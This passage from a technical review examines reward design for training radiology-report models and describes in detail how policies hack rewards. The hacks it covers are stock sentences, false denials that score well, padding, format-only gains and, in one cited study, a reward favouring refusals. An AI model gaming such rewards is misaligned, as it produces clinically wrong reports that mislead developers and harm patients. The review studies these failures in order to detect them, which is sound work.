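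However, all the tasks were maths problems with whole-number answers, and the only policy was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it produced a suspicious pattern in 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to its training data. Repetition and stock sentences are already common in generated medical reports, so they may not need to be added.

Most scores for medical reports also vary along a scale, whereas these judges either accepted or rejected an answer. A team could replace the false-positive rate with the average rise in reward when it adds the pattern to a report, divided by the usual spread of rewards in a group. But nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of, and exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs another pattern later replaced the first, so the team should repeat the audit as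 the policy changes.

### Swapped and missing images

A team can measure how much a model relies on stock sentences by having it write one report from a patient's image and another from a different patient's image, then scoring both against the first patient's reference report.

In *BrainDiff*, Patel and Liu (2026) did this with a model that compares two brain MRI studies of the same patient. The model normally also receives the report on the earlier study. The table gives the model's RadGraph F1 on 1,444 pairs of studies.

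| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans |
|---|---|---|
| With the earlier report | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Without the earlier report | 0.260 | 0.206 |

Swapping in the earlier report preserved 90% of the score. Even another patient's reference report scored 0.247, so almost two thirds of the model's score could be obtained without any information about the patient. The references probably overstate the value of the earlier report, because GPT-5.4 wrote them from the radiologists' reports on both studies.

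Blank images gave a score of 0.322. Patel and Liu prefer swaps because the model never saw blank images in training, so a lower score could partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Blank images can still expose an obvious failure. When *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) gave several chest X-ray models a completely black image, all the existing models still wrote text that CheXbert labelled with findings.

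Patel and Liu also trained the model to depend more on the scans. They penalised it when the correct earlier scans helped it predict the report no more than another patient's scans did, and withheld the earlier report in 30% of training steps. The effect of the correct scans on RadGraph F1 rose from 0.026 to 0.039, but the score fell from 0.390 to 0.384. A developer who looked only at the score would have chosen the model that made less use of the scans.

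For a team that trains on a reward, the change during training in the gap between rewards with the right images and with swapped images matters more than the gap's size. If the reward rises as fast with swapped images as with the right ones, the policy is probably learning what reports usually contain.

A swap can mislead when the two patients have the same findings, because their reports should then be similar. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this by making two swaps for each yes-or-no question about a finding. One replacement X-ray had the same label for that finding and the other had the opposite label. They then calculated

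image use = % of correct answers that change with the opposite label − % that change with the same label

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label changed and 25.7% when it didn't, a difference of 22.7 points. For Mistral-Small-4-119B the difference was 1.4 points, so it changed its answers about as often whether or not the label changed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question and scored 0.

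A team could apply this to reports by replacing the original image with each of two others and checking whether the statement about one finding changes. Both replacements should come from the same hospital as the original and show the same view, since the model's wording may otherwise change with the hospital.

If the model also receives text, the team should run the image-swap test with and without that text. *ModaLens* (2026) swapped the X-rays in questions to MedGemma-27B, and the answer changed in 20.9% of trials without a radiology report but in only 4.3% with one.

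Other versions alter only part of the image. *CheXmix* (2026) hides varying amounts of a chest X-ray and scores the resulting reports with GREEN and CheXbert. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) disrupts the region that each phrase seems to describe, then has the model answer again. The second method needs no reference report and can identify individual unsupported phrases, but it depends on software that may pick the wrong region. None of these tests shows that a report is correct, because a model can use the image and still misread it.

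### Monitoring during training

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, show why a team needs to check more than the reward curve. They trained models to read charts and to decide whether questions about images were safe to answer. On the charts, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value. On the safety task, a reward that favoured refusals rose while the quality of the smallest model's answers fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale.

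Yao and colleagues recommend tracking the newly rewarded failure rate. They take the answers that earn a higher reward than the model's answer to the same question before reward training, and calculate the share that a judge considers exploitation. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the gains in reward are concentrated on exploitative answers.

A higher-scoring answer with a fault doesn't prove that training introduced the fault, because the old answer may have had it too and received a lower reward. For medical reports, a better test would be to count cases where the reward rose and the new report contains an error that the old one didn't. Averages can hide such cases. With a better reward, the largest model's answers improved on average, but 26.4% were worse than before.

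The judge must also be independent of the reward. Yao and colleagues found that rewarding visual evidence helped when a language model checked it, but did harm when keyword matching was used instead. This is weak evidence, because the two checks were used on different tasks and the language model that supplied the reward also judged the results.

A team could test every saved version of the policy on the same 1,000 images, including 100 that each show one rare finding, such as a fracture. These numbers are invented.

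| Training step | Reward | Reward with swapped images | Held-out micro F1 | Words per report | False findings per 100 reports | Rare findings omitted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 52 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 52 | 28 | 52 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 51 | 25 | 64 |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 51 | 23 | 73 |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 50 | 22 | 80 |

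The first clear sign is an increase in omitted rare findings at step 200. Suppose that by then the policy misses 18 rare findings that it reported at the start and reports four that it originally missed. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Micro F1 keeps rising until step 300 because common findings dominate it. The gap between the right and the swapped images has narrowed by only 0.01 at step 200, and report length barely changes.

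A test that inserts errors into reports could have revealed the weakness before training, if replacing a sentence about a fracture with a stock normal one hardly lowered the score. Counting omissions requires enough rare cases. With ten cases instead of 100, the same change in the omission rate would be only one or two extra omissions, too few to distinguish from chance.

The team also needs to track false findings, especially if it starts penalising omissions. When Vosoughi and colleagues penalised omissions, one of their models marked a finding as present in 46.3% of 149 images labelled as not having it, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained without the penalty.

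A held-out score that doesn't use the reference report can catch errors that both the reward and the other scores miss. *RadRef* (2026) proposes such a score, uses it to rank reports by omissions, and compares the ranking with the judgement of two readers who looked at the X-rays. It also tests the number of statements in each report as a baseline, which is useful because longer reports tend to omit less.

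Clinicians should also read some of the reports alongside the images, without knowing which version of the policy wrote them. Reports whose reward has risen most since the start of training are more likely to reveal a trick than those with the highest rewards, many of which may be correct reports on healthy patients. If a trick appears in 5% of all reports but 30% of those with the largest gains, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no example, while 20 from the largest gains will almost certainly include one. The team still needs a random sample to estimate how common the trick is overall.

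## Reward designs meant to favour correct findings

To avoid the failures of any single score, recent proposals add scores together, change the reward partway through training, compare reports in new ways or penalise dangerous mistakes more heavily. Most of these rewards still contain a score described earlier and keep some of its weaknesses.

### Adding scores together

In its first stage of reward training, UniRG-CXR used

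reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × CheXbert similarity + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

Liu and colleagues combined the scores in their reward using the weights from RadCliQ. When they trained on one score at a time, the gains were less even and RadCliQ improved less. But in the combined reward, as in RadCliQ itself, a gain on one score can offset a loss on another. A 0.1 gain in BERTScore almost exactly offsets a 0.1 loss in RadGraph F1. The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR.

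| Training | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Imitation only | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reward only | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Imitation, then reward | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Reward training alone beat imitation on two of the three scores but did clearly worse on RadGraph F1. When the policy was first trained to imitate reports, reward training raised all three scores. This is more evidence that the starting policy matters as much as the reward.

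The main comparison with other models uses 1/RadCliQ, and RadCliQ consists mostly of scores that are also in the reward. Taking the reciprocal also exaggerates differences between good models. A drop in RadCliQ from 1.2 to 1.0 raises the reciprocal by 20%, but an equal drop from 0.6 to 0.4 raises it by 50%. UniRG-CXR's lead of more than 50% on two collections therefore reflects a smaller difference in RadCliQ than the percentage suggests.

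Two other tests are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU-Xray, and it still beat the earlier models on that collection and on 11,815 private studies. They also gave the model each patient's previous report and compared its output with a plain copy of that report. GPT-5 and MedGemma barely beat the copy, but UniRG-CXR beat it clearly, even when the patient's condition had changed.

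Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, combine more scores in a system called HiMed-RL. The reward includes BLEU, the correct format and grades from a language-model judge for accuracy, relevance and completeness. It also has a part meant to measure clinical concepts:

concept reward = ROUGE-L + METEOR + min(β × number of keywords found, cap)

The keywords come from medical vocabularies, and the bonus doesn't depend on the reference report. "No pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" both earn credit for "pneumothorax", whatever the X-ray shows. The cap limits the benefit of naming many different conditions. It is supposed to stop the model from repeating keywords, but the formula already counts each keyword only once.

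Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the reward one at a time and measured ROUGE-L. On MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L was 0.258 with the wording and concept rewards and 0.271 with the judge as well. ROUGE-L is part of the reward, so the increase doesn't show whether the judge made the findings more accurate.

They also tested HiMed-RL on PadChest-GR, a dataset it had not been trained on, using RaTEScore, a metric that is not part of the reward. The paper claims a 12.1% improvement over the second-best model, but that figure compares HiMed-RL's score of 0.371 with 0.331 for Lingshu, another medical model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came second in the same table with 0.348, so HiMed-RL's lead over the runner-up is 6.6%.

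The combined reward in *DobicVLM* can turn into a plain wording score. A report can earn 0.65 out of 1 for its headings, anatomical terms and length. The other 0.35 depends on how closely the wording of its conclusion matches the reference. Suppose the reference concludes "small left pleural effusion" and ROUGE-L measures the match. If two reports both earn the full 0.65, their scores can differ only in how much the wording of their conclusions overlaps with that phrase.

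| Conclusion | ROUGE-L | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| "no left pleural effusion" | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| "minor fluid beside the left lung" | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The false conclusion receives a higher reward. If the developers train with GRPO, the 0.65 also stops affecting the advantages once every report in a group receives it. The advantages then depend only on the wording of the conclusion, and a false finding elsewhere in the report is not penalised.

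### Changing the reward during training

Wang and colleagues don't keep the weights in HiMed-RL fixed. At training step t, the wording, concept and format rewards have the weight

max(1 − t/10,000, 0.1)

and the judge has the rest. The model therefore learns mostly from shared wording at first and mostly from the judge later.

The paper describes reward hacking in the early phase. One report earned a high wording reward although it described "diffuse interstitial opacities" and also said that the lungs were clear. Its conclusion, pneumonia and heart failure, did not match the reference. A later report, written after the judge's weight had increased, was consistent and correct. These are single examples, but the average RaTEScore was also higher with the five weight schedules tested (0.535 to 0.544) than with fixed, equal weights (0.525).

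Lu and colleagues use the opposite order in DEER. Their reward is

CheXbert F1 + γ × BLEU-2

with γ at 0 in the first phase and 0.25 in the second, so the model learns about findings first and wording later. They compared this with two simpler rewards.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
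| F1 first, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style, but the F1 scores differ by at most 0.006, which is too little to support this. If F1 varies between reports with a standard deviation of about 0.4, an average over the 3,858 test reports has a standard error of about 0.006. Testing all three models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the table gives only one result per reward, and another training run could easily change the order.

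The differences in BLEU-4 are much larger. The score was 0.094 before reward training. Training on F1 alone halved it, and the two-phase reward restored it. The experiment therefore shows that developers can restore the usual wording of reports without visibly lowering CheXbert F1, but it doesn't show that the order matters for accuracy. Neither team ran the obvious test of reversing its own schedule.

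DEER also changes how GRPO assigns credit. Lu and colleagues multiply the report's advantage by a separate weight for each token:

weight = 1 + influence of the token on CheXbert's labels

They measure this influence only for conditions that are positive in the reference report. "Effusion" should therefore get more weight than "there is" when the patient has an effusion. To check the weights, they hid the most important tenth of the tokens in 10,000 reports. This changed CheXbert's labels in 32.7% of cases, compared with 16.4% when they hid tokens at random.

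Lu and colleagues' last change was to select training images so that fewer groups of reports would all receive the same reward. They had the model write ten reports for each image and favoured images for which CheXbert's labels varied between reports. They kept a fifth of the images, and the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 35.5% to 16.9%.

CheXbert thus supplies the reward, the token weights, the choice of images and the main test score. GREEN and RadGraph F1 were not used in DEER's training, so they are a better check. In the next table, DiTPO is DEER without image selection. EKAGen learned by imitation only, and OISA learned from preference data it generated itself.

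| Model | Images used for reward training | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKAGen | none | 0.397 | 0.282 | 0.246 |
| OISA | all | 0.504 | 0.327 | 0.254 |
| Ordinary GRPO | all | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| DiTPO | all | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| DEER | 20% | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that DEER matched DiTPO's F1 with a fifth of the images. But DEER was clearly worse than DiTPO on the other two scores, and worse even than EKAGen, whose F1 was far lower. DEER also found more conditions than DiTPO (higher recall), but a larger share of those it reported were wrong (lower precision). Token weighting looks much better with all the images, since DiTPO beat ordinary GRPO on all three scores.

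On IU-Xray, which DEER had not trained on, it had the best F1 in the comparison, but only by 0.230 to 0.225.

Other developers change the training algorithm rather than the reward. Lu and colleagues describe *EditGRPO* as a mixed-policy algorithm intended to make training more stable. A more stable algorithm can still train the model to write incorrect reports if the reward scores those reports highest.

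### Comparing labels and sentences as vectors

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MRG-R1*, wanted a reward that distinguishes a finding the report rules out from one it doesn't mention. They turn CheXbert's labels for 13 conditions into numbers: 1 for present or uncertain, −1 for absent and 0 for not mentioned. The reward is based on the cosine similarity s between the two lists of numbers:

reward = max((s − m) / (1 − m), 0)

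The margin m removes the reward for weak matches. Unlike CheXbert F1, this formula penalises denying a finding more than omitting it. But it brings back the reward for stock sentences, which F1 on positive labels had largely removed. For example, if the reference reports an effusion and rules out pneumothorax, consolidation and oedema, the formula rewards stock denials of the last three.

| Generated report | Cosine similarity | CheXbert F1 |
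|---|---|---|
| Rules out the other three, doesn't mention the effusion | 0.87 | 0 |
| Rules out all four | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reports the effusion and nothing else | 0.50 | 1 |

A report that omits the only abnormality has by far the highest similarity. A report that mentions only the effusion gets no higher a score than one that denies it. The margin can't reverse this order. Uncertain findings count as present, so a tentative finding also gets as much reward as a definite one.

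The results on CheXbert F1 were nonetheless good. The team started with HuatuoGPT-Vision, a general medical model, and trained separate versions with different rewards.

| Training | F1, MIMIC-CXR | F1, IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| Imitation | 14.6 | 5.0 |
| Wording scores (BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr) | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| Format only | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| CheXbert F1 | 29.7 | 44.8 |
| Cosine reward | 38.7 | 49.7 |
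| Cosine reward and format | 40.4 | 51.9 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the wording reward left the model less accurate than before training. Gundersen and colleagues got good results from GLEU, and Guo and colleagues from BLEU-4, but both teams started with a model that had learned to imitate reports well. The model here had not, and in that case shared wording may be a poor indicator of whether the findings are correct.

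Surprisingly, the format reward, which only checks that the model writes its reasoning before the report, raised F1 by 7 points on MIMIC-CXR and 23 on IU-Xray. Some of the improvement in such experiments may therefore come from getting the model to write a proper report. The cosine reward still added a lot on MIMIC-CXR. But the only test score was CheXbert F1, which uses the same labels as the cosine reward, so we can't tell from the table whether the model exploited CheXbert's mistakes.

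Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, avoid labels and compare whole sentences. A general-purpose language model turns each sentence into an embedding. The distance between two sentences is half of 1 minus their cosine similarity, and each sentence looks for its nearest match in the other report. The team tested two ways of combining these distances:

- Chamfer distance is the average distance from each generated sentence to its nearest reference sentence, averaged with the same figure in the other direction.
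- Hausdorff distance is the largest of all these nearest-match distances, so it depends only on the worst match.

The reward is 1 minus the distance, calculated separately for the findings and the impression. Sentence order doesn't affect it, which makes sense because radiologists can list findings in different orders.

Negation can still defeat both versions. Suppose a reference has four sentences and a program copies three of them exactly. The fourth is "There is a small left pleural effusion." With invented cosine similarities of 0.9 for a denial, 0.8 for a correct paraphrase and 0.5 for the closest unrelated sentence, the rewards are:

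| Fourth sentence | Chamfer reward | Hausdorff reward |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the effusion | 0.988 | 0.95 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| Left out | 0.969 | 0.75 |

The denial ranks first, as it did with BLEU-1. The Chamfer reward also encourages padding, because adding another correct sentence about a normal finding lowers the average distance of the generated sentences from the reference. The Hausdorff reward doesn't have this problem, but one unpredictable sentence in the reference, such as a note about a phone call, can determine the reward of every report in the group.

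Gulluk and colleagues trained three models on each of two collections. None of the scores in the next table was part of the reward. The format reward is the baseline because the other two rewards include it.

| Collection and reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, format only | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Chamfer | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Hausdorff | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |
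| ReXGradient, format only | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.692 |
| ReXGradient, Chamfer | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.718 |
| ReXGradient, Hausdorff | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.699 |

Most of the scores rose slightly, but the averages include some losses. On ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward lowered the smallest model's RadGraph F1 from 0.247 after imitation training to 0.224, but raised its BERTScore and CheXbert F1.

Another result suggests a possible problem with the Chamfer reward. Gulluk and colleagues sampled several reports per image from four trained versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and picked the one most similar to the training reports. This raised scores by 5% to 15% for the version trained on format alone, but changed them by 0.5% or less for the Chamfer version, whose results from five random seeds agreed to three decimal places. The Chamfer version therefore seems to write almost the same report each time it is given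 the same image. This could be because it is confident and correct, or because it has settled on a typical report for every patient. Swapping the images between patients would show which explanation is right.

### Weighting misses and false findings

Missing a pneumothorax is usually worse than missing a minor change. To reflect this, Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, give each condition c a weight w_c and add up the results for the impression:

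impression reward = Σ w_c × (1 if correctly reported, −1 if missed, −1 if falsely reported)

A condition that is correctly left out earns 0. The weights make serious conditions count for more in the total, but they don't lower the probability at which reporting a serious condition becomes the better choice. If a pneumothorax has weight w and probability p, reporting it earns w(2p − 1) on average, and leaving it out earns −wp. Reporting is better whenever p is above one third. Because w cancels out, this threshold is the same for a tension pneumothorax as for a harmless scar.

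To lower the threshold for reporting dangerous conditions, the designers would have to penalise a miss more than a false finding. If the penalty for missing a pneumothorax were four times the penalty for falsely reporting one, reporting it would raise the expected reward at any probability above one sixth.

Du and colleagues add a second reward, for consistency. A report earns 1 point if every condition in its impression also appears in its findings, and 0 otherwise. An impression that names no conditions always earns the point, so "no acute abnormality" scores 1 even when it follows a list of serious findings.

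The ablation results on MIMIC-CXR are hard to interpret. With only a general reward for wording and facts, CheXbert F1 was 0.368. Adding the impression reward lowered it to 0.359, adding the consistency reward left it at 0.368, and adding both raised it to 0.394. The two rewards may only help in combination, but without repeated runs the gain could be chance. The rewards and the tests of F1 and consistency both use CheXbert's labels. Du and colleagues also report improvements on carotid ultrasound, where F1 for three conditions was 0.519, compared with 0.469 for the next best model.

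Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user choose the balance between misses and false findings. Their clinical reward is

λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

and it makes up 90% of the total, with wording scores making up the rest. During training, the model receives a random λ between 0 and 1 for each image and learns to write accordingly. A hospital could then set λ low for screening, where a miss is costly, and high when it wants to confirm a diagnosis. In the tests, precision rose and recall fell as λ increased, so the control worked.

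A weighted average of precision and recall is easier to exploit than F1, however. Suppose a patient has two of CheXbert's 12 abnormalities.

| Generated report | Reward at λ = 0.3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Names one of the two, no false findings | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Names all 12 abnormalities | 0.75 | 0.29 |

For this patient, listing every condition earns a higher reward whenever λ is below 0.375. The model trained with a λ of 0.3 did not list them all. About half of the conditions it reported were in the reference (precision 0.505), and it found about two thirds of the conditions in the reference (recall 0.656).

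With that setting, Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.505 for the best earlier model. They took the earlier results from other papers, so part of the gap could come from a different way of averaging F1. They also removed repeated sentences from the reports before scoring, so the results don't show how much repetition the model had learned.

Another result in their ablation also favours wording scores. F1 was 0.459 without the clinical reward but with rewards compared within groups, as in GRPO, and only 0.423 with the clinical reward but without this comparison. The training method made at least as much difference here as the clinical content of the reward.

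### How independently the designs were tested

The table shows what each team's main results include besides scores that were part of the reward.

| Design | Scores outside the reward | Collection not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | RaTEScore | IU-Xray and a private collection |
| HiMed-RL | RaTEScore | PadChest-GR |
| DEER | GREEN, RadGraph F1 | IU-Xray |
| SDR | BERTScore, RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 | no |
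| RadHiera | unclear, as the general reward's scores aren't named | no |
| MRG-R1 | no, only CheXbert F1 | no |
| Precision–recall control | no | no |

The main results for HiMed-RL, DEER, SDR, RadHiera, MRG-R1 and precision–recall control include no ratings by radiologists, but Chen and colleagues plan a study with human readers.

Even a score outside the reward can rise for the wrong reason. Gulluk and colleagues also applied their selection method to general models they had not trained. They sampled several reports for each image and kept the one most similar to the training reports, without checking it against the image or the patient's reference report. With one set of instructions, this raised Mistral-Small's CheXbert F1 from 0.522 to 0.619 and its RadGraph F1 from 0.053 to 0.073. These are the best results from many versions of the method, so they are somewhat too high. They still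 suggest that a model can improve on both finding scores partly by writing more typical reports, which is also how a policy exploits a reward for shared wording.
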